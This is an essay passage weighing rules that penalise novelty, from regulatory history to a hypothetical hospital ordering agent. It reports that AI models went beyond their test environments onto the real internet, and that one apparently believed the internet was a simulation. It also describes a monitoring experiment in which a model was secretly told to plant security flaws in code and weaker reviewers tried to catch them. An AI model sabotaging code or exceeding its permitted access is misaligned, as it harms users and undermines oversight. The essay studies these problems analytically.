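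The two methods put the burden of proof on different parties. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected a workplace limit on benzene because the responsible agency had not shown that the limit would reduce a significant risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, can keep a new food additive off the market just because nobody has proved it safe. Compliance costs also favour old risks over new ones. The Court accepted a limit on cotton dust that officials expected to leave 15 per cent of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter limit would have cost the industry too much. But a firm may have to spend $20 million on tests for a new pesticide, and it will not submit even a perfectly safe one if the expected profit is $19 million.

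Huber mainly argues that most new products replace something, so blocking one leaves people with whatever they used before. The FDA banned a type of plastic bottle because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink. The alternative was glass, and exploding glass bottles had been injuring tens of thousands of Americans a year. The FDA had no legal power to compare the two. Huber thinks Congress accepts such results because it gives almost no weight to benefits that people never receive, which is the kind of bias the reversal tests are meant to expose.

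The bottle ban shows that a rule aimed at new things can keep a more dangerous old one in use, but a few examples can't show how often this happens. Huber also claims, without giving figures, that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. If that were true, there would be little need to screen new technologies.

### The boilers that stayed open

Coal power provides much better evidence. Since 1977, New Source Review, a programme under the US Clean Air Act, has required large new coal boilers to remove most of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. In practice this meant installing a scrubber. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run. Congress exempted existing boilers unless their owners substantially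 modified them. Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years of service, but more than 40 per cent of those active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) explains why an exemption can have this effect. An owner keeps a machine until the rising cost of maintaining it equals what it earns. Suppose, ignoring interest, that a boiler costs 450 to build, and that its yearly maintenance cost starts at zero and rises by 1 each year. The boiler has to earn 30 a year to pay for itself, and the owner will close it after 30 years, when maintenance also costs 30 a year. If a scrubber raises the price of a new boiler to 648, nobody will build one until electricity prices have risen enough for a boiler to earn 36 a year. At those prices, the owner of an old boiler without a scrubber will keep it for 36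 years instead of 30.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 study, measures the exemption's actual effect by comparing exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences in state pollution rules. It estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, which implies a fall from about 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. If those rates lasted for 30 years, 62 per cent of the exempt boilers would still be open, compared with 29 per cent without the exemption. The exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The team estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year. Their 2022 draft estimate was up to $65 billion, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its cost.

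The programme could also discourage improvements to old plants. An owner who made an old boiler more efficient might run it more, and regulators could then classify the work as a major modification and apply the rules for new plants. Stavins describes the line between upkeep and improvement as murky, and some owners had reason to put off even maintenance.

Other studies found less harm. Stavins reports one in which environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983, but a plant's age mostly had no significant effect on its emissions. This may be because new plants in the 1970s were little more efficient than those they would have replaced. The economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated that the stricter American standards for new cars in 1981 reduced sales by 2 to 5 per cent over five years, as people kept their old cars for longer. Carbon monoxide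 emissions were about 1 per cent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but 4.5 per cent lower by 1990. Cars wear out much sooner than boilers, so cleaner cars soon replaced the older ones.

These studies test a rule that treats new things more strictly than old ones. New Source Review also resembles an agent's fixed penalty for novelty, since it made new boilers more expensive instead of banning them. But Congress wasn't acting on a suspicion that new boilers were dangerous. Fitting a scrubber during construction is cheaper than adding one later, and established firms benefit from rules that burden newcomers. Regulators also knew which pollutant they were controlling. The studies therefore show the drawbacks such a rule can have, but not how well it protects people from a danger nobody has identified.

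### The cost of slow approval

Patients in the United States have to wait for the FDA to approve a new medicine before they can get it. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, the first of which Congress passed in 1992, drug companies pay fees that allow the agency to employ more reviewers and decide sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the faster decisions saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, less than a third of even the lowest estimate of the gain. To reach that upper limit, they assumed that faster review was responsible for every withdrawal and that none of the withdrawn drugs had helped anyone.

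Philipson and colleagues calculated an economic gain and converted it into years of life, without counting patients. They had data only on approval dates, withdrawal dates and sales, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their figure for harm also leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market.

The delay came from a rule about novelty, because only new drugs need approval. The study is good evidence that waiting for approval harms patients' health. But the Acts made screening faster without abolishing it, so the study gives no reason to think that patients would be better off if companies could sell untested drugs.

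### Forty years before the first warning

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are probably the best historical example for someone who thinks novelty itself is a hazard. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 to replace refrigerator coolants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, so a regulator who compared them with the older coolants, as Huber recommends, would have approved them at once.

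According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the signal for action on CFCs came only in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica 11 years later. As Boyer-Kassem pointed out, nobody could have listed this danger in advance, so a rule triggered only by a plausible account of harm would not have stopped CFCs, though a rule that counted their newness against them might have.

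A trial of CFCs would have had to last a very long time to reveal the harm. A few years in a few thousand refrigerators would have shown nothing wrong. By 1974 CFCs had been in use for more than 40 years, and their replacements were new, so a novelty-averse agent choosing a coolant that year would have stayed with CFCs. Some companies responded to the evidence instead. Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*

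Leaded petrol also did great harm, but its novelty mattered less because people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Companies went on selling it for decades after what the agency calls a "one day trial" in 1925, despite warnings at the time from senior public health scientists. Regulators needed only to act on ordinary evidence, but the industry controlled nearly all the research until the 1970s.

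### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that it leads regulators to restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second collection of case studies. The chapter expands on their 2007 journal article with Krayer von Krauss, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Joel Tickner had also written for the newsletter that promoted the Wingspread statement, so he was no more neutral than Huber.

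The researchers searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of which came from a few works, several by well-known critics of regulation. The researchers confirmed a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk.

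| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They classed only four of the critics' 88 examples as false alarms, a poor result for the critics, who had presumably chosen their best examples. But the proportion depends heavily on the undecided cases. Among the 32 cases classed as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If all the undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. Neither number is an error rate for precaution, because the cases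 were not a random sample of regulators' precautionary decisions.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original article had classed some very uncertain risks as real on weak grounds. It classed some as real because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure, and others because a company had contaminated its own product. He argued that such criteria could hide false alarms.

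The count also doesn't measure whether the response to a real risk was sensible. It lists "DDT and malaria" among the real risks, but a pesticide can be harmful and still save more lives than it takes. The count omits products that never reached a regulator, like Huber's pesticide with its $19 million profit. It also weights every case equally, regardless of how many people the decision affected.

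Some decisions about whether to allow a new technology are hard to judge even two centuries later. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* describes a hypothetical regulator with modern scientific knowledge who has to decide whether to allow the first steam engine. Steam power led to climate change and deadlier wars, but it also helped lift much of humanity out of scarcity.

The four confirmed false alarms have little to do with restricting new things. One was a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn in case a blight ruined the harvest again. Another was a cancer warning put on saccharin because of tests on rats, when the sweetener was already about a century old. The FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation comes closest to restricting something new, but the technique dated from 1916, and the agency withdrew an approval in 1968 because of worrying results in animals.

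The fourth was an attempt in 1976 to vaccinate every American against a new strain of flu, after an outbreak among soldiers at one army base killed one of them. An adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The government instead went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 people who had the vaccine, compared with fewer than one in a million of those who didn't. That suggests 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated, where fewer than 40 would have been normal. Both the virus and the scale of the vaccination were new, so President Ford could not have used a rule against novelty to decide which was more dangerous.

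The review therefore tests precaution in general. It weakens the claim that regulators constantly raise false alarms, but it provides almost no evidence about a rule that treats an action's newness as a mark against it, regardless of what else is known about it.

### How far the lessons apply to agents

Huber noticed that getting approval for one large nuclear plant costs less than getting it for two plants half the size, so screening encourages firms to build bigger plants and to sell pesticides that kill more kinds of insect. This effect could be worse with agents, because regulators make a small number of large decisions while an agent may make thousands of small ones a day. If the hospital's medicine agent applied a fixed penalty of 40 to each new plan, it would reject four separate improvements worth 15 a month each, but accept a single plan that combined them and was worth 60. That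 one sweeping change would be harder to check and to reverse than four small ones.

On the other hand, frequent decisions produce a lot of data. Economists needed decades of records to measure the boiler exemption's effects. Huber pointed out that consumers don't know what they have lost when a product never reaches them, but an agent can keep a list of every option it refused because it was new. A pharmacist who read that list after a month could try a few of the options that seemed the biggest losses.

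A hospital that finds its agent's novelty penalty is blocking good plans can also lower the penalty the same day. The boiler exemption lasted for decades, partly because the owners of old plants had a financial reason to defend it. A novelty penalty would therefore probably do less harm than the boiler exemption did, as long as somebody is watching the agent. If nobody is watching, it could do more, because exempt boilers eventually wear out, while an agent could keep using a bad ordering plan indefinitely.

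Like Wildavsky's trial and error, changing a rule quickly helps only when people notice the harm quickly. The hospital would discover an insulin shortage within days, but it could use a product like CFCs for 40 years before anyone saw a reason to stop.

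## Rules that count novelty only alongside other signs of danger

CFCs were new in 1930, but so were many products that never did comparable harm. CFCs stood out because they were chemically stable enough to last for decades and because they spread through the whole atmosphere. A regulator could therefore adopt a narrower rule that treats novelty as a reason for caution only when other signs of danger are present.

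### Hansson's earthworm

In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better than the common one and would eventually replace it. Hansson thinks it would be reasonable to refuse the worm even if biologists had settled every specific worry, such as erosion and disease, because it might do harm that nobody has thought of.

Nobody could act if they took this attitude to every decision, and it can stop people from learning. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist, but researchers might still not know that if they had heeded the warning and stopped their experiments.

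Hansson therefore proposes four criteria for taking unknown dangers seriously. One is that acting must be much more uncertain than not acting. Releasing the worm meets this criterion, because it is much more uncertain than keeping the old one. Building a new bridge between Sweden and Denmark does not, because although the bridge might somehow lead to a nuclear war, so might not building it. Hansson regards this asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient. The other criteria are novelty, effects without a known limit in space or time, and interference with a complex system in balance, such as an ecosystem, which may never recover from a major disturbance.

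His example shows that whether something counts as novel depends on how it is described. Physicists have sometimes feared that a more powerful particle accelerator would create a kind of matter that swallowed the Earth. They dismissed the fear because particles from space hit the Earth all the time with the same energy or more, so the new machine would not produce a new kind of collision. An agent applying this criterion should ask which feature of an action could do the damage, and whether that feature is new.

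The hospital's new ordering plan is more uncertain than the old one, but it affects only that hospital, which can switch back. If every hospital adopted the plan in the same month, it could disrupt the national supply of medicines, and Hansson's criteria would support much more caution. Hansson offers these criteria only as an informal aid to judgment, without weights, so an agent's designer would still have to decide how much each one counts.

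Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, builds the criteria into a five-step procedure. For the ordering plan, it might go like this:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments on different sides. The plan could leave patients without insulin in a flu wave, or it could save money that pays for another pharmacist.
2. Ask scientists to make these arguments more specific or refute them, for example by checking insulin use in past flu seasons.
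3. Apply the two symmetry tests described earlier.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are by their novelty, lack of limits and interference with complex systems.
5. Use "hypothetical retrospection" to find a course of action that people could defend afterwards.

For the last step, the hospital board could imagine several ways the next year might go and ask whether, given what it knows now, it could defend today's decision in each. In one, the new plan has left patients without insulin. In another, the board kept the old plan and 12 more patients went without a drug they needed, although there was good evidence that the new plan would have helped most of them. The board could probably defend adopting the new plan while keeping the old insulin reserve.

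The exercise makes the board consider the harm of refusing as well as accepting. But it covers only futures somebody can imagine, and a board that fears blame may find inaction too easy to defend.

### When to plan for the worst

Stephen Gardiner's core precautionary principle (2006), the worst-case rule described earlier, leaves out novelty. It applies only when probabilities are unreliable, further gains matter little, and the other options could realistically have unacceptable outcomes.

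Suppose the medicine agent is short of storage space and considers deleting the backups of patients' medicine records, which it has never done before. It doesn't know how likely the hospital is to need them, and deleting them would save only a little money. In the worst case, the main system fails and nobody knows which patients are allergic to which drugs. Computer systems sometimes fail, so all four conditions hold and the agent should keep the backups. The Claude models that reached the real internet during security tests were in a similar position, since the benefit of finishing an exercise was small compared with the harm of breaking into a stranger's computers.

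Most of the agent's work doesn't meet the conditions. Years of records give fairly reliable probabilities for paracetamol demand. When the ordering network fails, the probabilities are unreliable, but no option secures an acceptable minimum and every extra vial of insulin matters. Research usually fails the second condition because people do it for the large gains.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic is hard to apply. According to Hopster, other philosophers call similar requirements an "anti-paranoia requirement" or a "de minimis requirement", after the legal maxim that the law ignores trifles. People usually apply such a requirement by setting a minimum probability, but Gardiner's principle is for cases without reliable probabilities. An agent could instead look for a known mechanism or a similar past failure, but if it required one, it would miss dangers like the hole in the ozone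 layer.

"Unacceptable" also needs a definition. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) discusses Petrenko and McArthur's proposal that the decisive question is whether serious harm could fall on people who have not freely agreed to the risk. Playing Russian roulette may be a person's own business, but pointing the gun at someone else without their consent is wrong even if the chance of killing them is one in millions. Patients have not agreed to lose their records, and those on the elderly ward have not agreed to go without insulin either, so this definition does not favour old practices.

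Other critics reject parts of the principle. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, argues that dislike of risk is a better foundation for precaution than dislike of unknown probabilities. If so, a hospital that knew its chance of losing its records was exactly one in 1,000 could still give that outcome extra weight. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, and that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better.

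In *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe (2015) takes a more gradual view, on which a harm should count for at least as much as a benefit of the same size. The risks of other options become harder to justify if one option already gives everyone affected an acceptable mix of risks and chances of benefit. So the hospital would give up more benefit for safety if its usual plan was good enough than if patients were already suffering under it.

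### Trade-offs first, then precaution

Stewart, whose theorems show how precaution conflicts with trade-offs, suggests applying the two in turn. The decision-maker starts with a set of probabilities that the evidence allows and keeps each option that has the highest expected value under at least one of them. From those options, the decision-maker then picks the one whose lowest expected value is highest.

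In the earlier example, the new ordering plan's chance of failure was between 1 and 30 per cent. Each plan is best at one end of that range, so both pass the first step, and the hospital keeps the usual plan because its worst case is better. If evidence narrows the range to between 0 and 5 per cent, the new plan is better across the whole range, and the rule eliminates the usual plan at the first step. Under this rule, a lack of precedent matters only because it widens the range of probabilities.

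The first step can also remove a sensible compromise. Suppose a shortage will hit either drug A or drug B, and the chance that it hits A could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. A full reserve of the right drug is worth 100, a full reserve of the wrong one is worth nothing, and half a reserve of each is worth 45 whichever drug runs short.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
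|---|---|---|
| Full reserve of A | 10 | 90 |
| Full reserve of B | 10 | 90 |
| Half of each | 45 | 45 |

Whatever the probability, one of the full reserves is worth at least 50 on average, so Stewart's rule rejects the compromise. A worst-case planner would choose the compromise, and so would many hospital managers.

Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. Taken literally, this rule lets a tiny difference in the chance of disaster outweigh any benefit. Stewart accepts that some people will dislike both orders because they think a very large advantage in safety or benefit should outweigh a small loss in the other, but knows of no precise and coherent version of that view.

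### A penalty that adjusts itself

The rules so far require judgment before each action. The method that Overman and Bayati published in May 2026 relies more on what happens afterwards. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest

U − λ × Δ

Here U is the agent's own score for the action, and Δ is how differently a group of reviewers score it from a cautious default. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. After each action, the system updates it:

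new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the step size. With a target of 5 per cent and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out the rise from one harmful action, and one harmful action in 20 is exactly the 5 per cent target.

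The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. If λ gets high enough, call it λ_safe, the agent always chooses the default, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. So λ can never rise more than one step above λ_safe, and this limits the total harm. Over N actions:

share of harmful actions ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/N

where λ₀ is the starting value. If λ_safe is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the last term is 11/N. This adds 11 percentage points to the limit after 100 actions, but only about 1 point after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if somebody picks the situations to trip the agent up.

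Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each one. When writing the most thorough fix, it had a 50 per cent chance of receiving a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. The quickest fix served as the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix, each with access to only four other files from the project.

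| Setting | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to most of its targets, but it would have done so even with poor reviewers, because λ would rise until the agent fell back on the default often enough. The number of problems solved is a better test of the reviewers, and at the 5 per cent target it was only 2.3 points higher than if the agent had always used the default. The system also learned after every choice whether the fix contained a flaw, which a real company often wouldn't know.

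Adjusting the penalty helps when conditions change. In one test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 per cent. With a 5 per cent target, the method let flaws through in 6.1 per cent of cases during the worst phase, compared with 18.2 per cent for a method based on majority votes.

Another test compared the adjusting agent with one that had a fixed penalty, in a simulated landscape where moving could harm wildlife that was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In sample runs, the fixed-penalty agent did more harm in summer and once waited 33 steps in winter. The adjusting agent did more harm in winter but explored nearly twice as many squares. At similar overall rates of harm, the adjusting agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-penalty agent earned 62. A fixed penalty for novelty would probably have the same weakness, because its designer has to choose one level of caution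 for all seasons.

This method has nearly the opposite fault to the Golden Handcuffs agent's. It learns from harm that has already happened, so a long safe run makes it less cautious just before a first disaster. Overman and Bayati accept that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Delayed feedback also weakens the guarantee. If the system learns the result of each action D actions later, the limit rises by D/N. For an agent making 26,000 decisions a year, a one-year delay would add 10 percentage points after ten years. A delay of 40 years, as with CFCs, would make the guarantee useless for most of a century.

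### Making the new familiar in stages

A staged trial limits the damage an untried action can do while people learn about it. Researchers in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening this way, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with AI support. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) found in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* that screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, although that difference could have been due to chance.

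The trial was large, with roughly 53,000 women receiving AI-supported screening. The main safeguard was that radiologists still read the scans. The researchers also had a comparison group and tracked which women later developed cancer. A ban on novelty would have prevented the trial. But the results don't show how well the software would do without radiologists, and using it that way would be a new step that needs its own trial.

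The hospital could start its new ordering plan with paracetamol, extend it to 50 medicines, and add insulin last. Each stage would limit the plan's effects in space and time, which also addresses one of Hansson's concerns. But a short trial can miss rare failures, and some problems appear only at full scale. If the plan keeps stocks of all 500 medicines low, one late delivery could affect every ward.

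### Four actions under six rules

The differences between the rules are clearest when they apply to the same cases. Suppose an agent is considering four actions:

- trying a proof strategy that no mathematician has used, with a computer to check the result
- placing the hospital's first order for 900 vials of insulin
- deleting the backups of patients' records for the first time
- filling insulin orders first come, first served, as the pharmacy always has, although the elderly ward goes short.

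| Rule | New proof strategy | Order for 900 vials | Deleting backups | Old insulin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on novelty | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Hansson's criteria | Permit | Permit | Call for caution | Don't apply |
| Gardiner's principle | Doesn't apply | Usually doesn't apply | Forbids | Doesn't apply |
| Stewart's rule | Permits | Depends on the worst case | Forbids | Forbids if a fairer rule is always better |
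| Calibrated conservatism | Permits if the penalty is low | Depends on recent results | May permit | Permits if it is the default |
| Staged trials | Permit | Permit in part | Permit after a waiting period | Permit a trial of a fairer rule |

The proof strategy is completely new, but a failed proof harms nobody, so only the ban clearly forbids it. Calibrated conservatism could also discourage it if the reviewers scored it very differently from the default, even if they all thought it was better.

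The rules disagree more about the insulin order. If the agent orders too much, the hospital wastes money, but if it orders too little, patients may go without. Stewart's rule would therefore favour the larger order whenever a surge in demand was plausible enough for that order to pass the first step. Under a staged approach, the agent might order 700 vials now and the rest once the pharmacist had confirmed the demand. The ban would keep the order at a familiar size even as the hospital's stock ran out.

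Calibrated conservatism is the most permissive rule in the backups case. After 10,000 safe medicine orders, its penalty may be close to zero, even though those orders provide no evidence about the danger of deleting records. The agent could delete the backups unless the reviewers objected strongly. Under the other rules, it would keep the backups, or at least keep them recoverable for a time.

Most of the alternatives don't fully cover the old insulin rule. Hansson's criteria are for unknown dangers and Gardiner's principle is for unreliable probabilities, but the hospital knows quite well who goes short. Both leave the case to an ordinary comparison of benefits and harms, which the agent would also need a rule for. Calibrated conservatism can make matters worse. If the old practice is the default and the system records each shortage on the elderly ward as harm, every shortage raises λ and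 makes the agent favour the practice that caused it even more. Its guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes a harmless default.

### Judging what can be undone

A defender of the ban can reply that these narrower rules depend on judgments that are least reliable in new situations. An agent often has to estimate how far an action's effects will spread and whether anybody can reverse them. It may delete the backups because it believes a second copy still exists, when somebody removed that copy last year. An official in 1930 might have assumed that a coolant sealed inside a refrigerator would stay there. Claude Mythos 5 had convinced itself that the real internet was a simulation, so it would probably have judged its actions there to be harmless. By comparison, the defender says, an agent can check its records to find out whether something has happened before.

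This is a serious objection to letting an agent judge reversibility alone. But novelty is also hard to judge, because whether an action counts as new depends on how the agent describes it. An agent that has deleted thousands of temporary files may classify the backups as one more folder to delete. A ban on novel actions would then allow the deletion, while checking whether anyone could restore the files might prevent it.

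The hospital can also make many actions reversible without relying on the agent's judgment. Its storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days, and its suppliers can refuse orders above a spending limit until a pharmacist signs. These safeguards work equally well for new mistakes and familiar ones.

Where no such safeguard exists, the agent could treat an effect as permanent until somebody has shown how to undo it. This brings back strong precaution's burden of proof, and the agent will sometimes refuse harmless actions because nobody has tested how to reverse them. But the proponent only has to show that people can reverse the action, which is usually easier than showing that it will never do harm. For the backups, a technician could delete one unimportant file and try to restore it.
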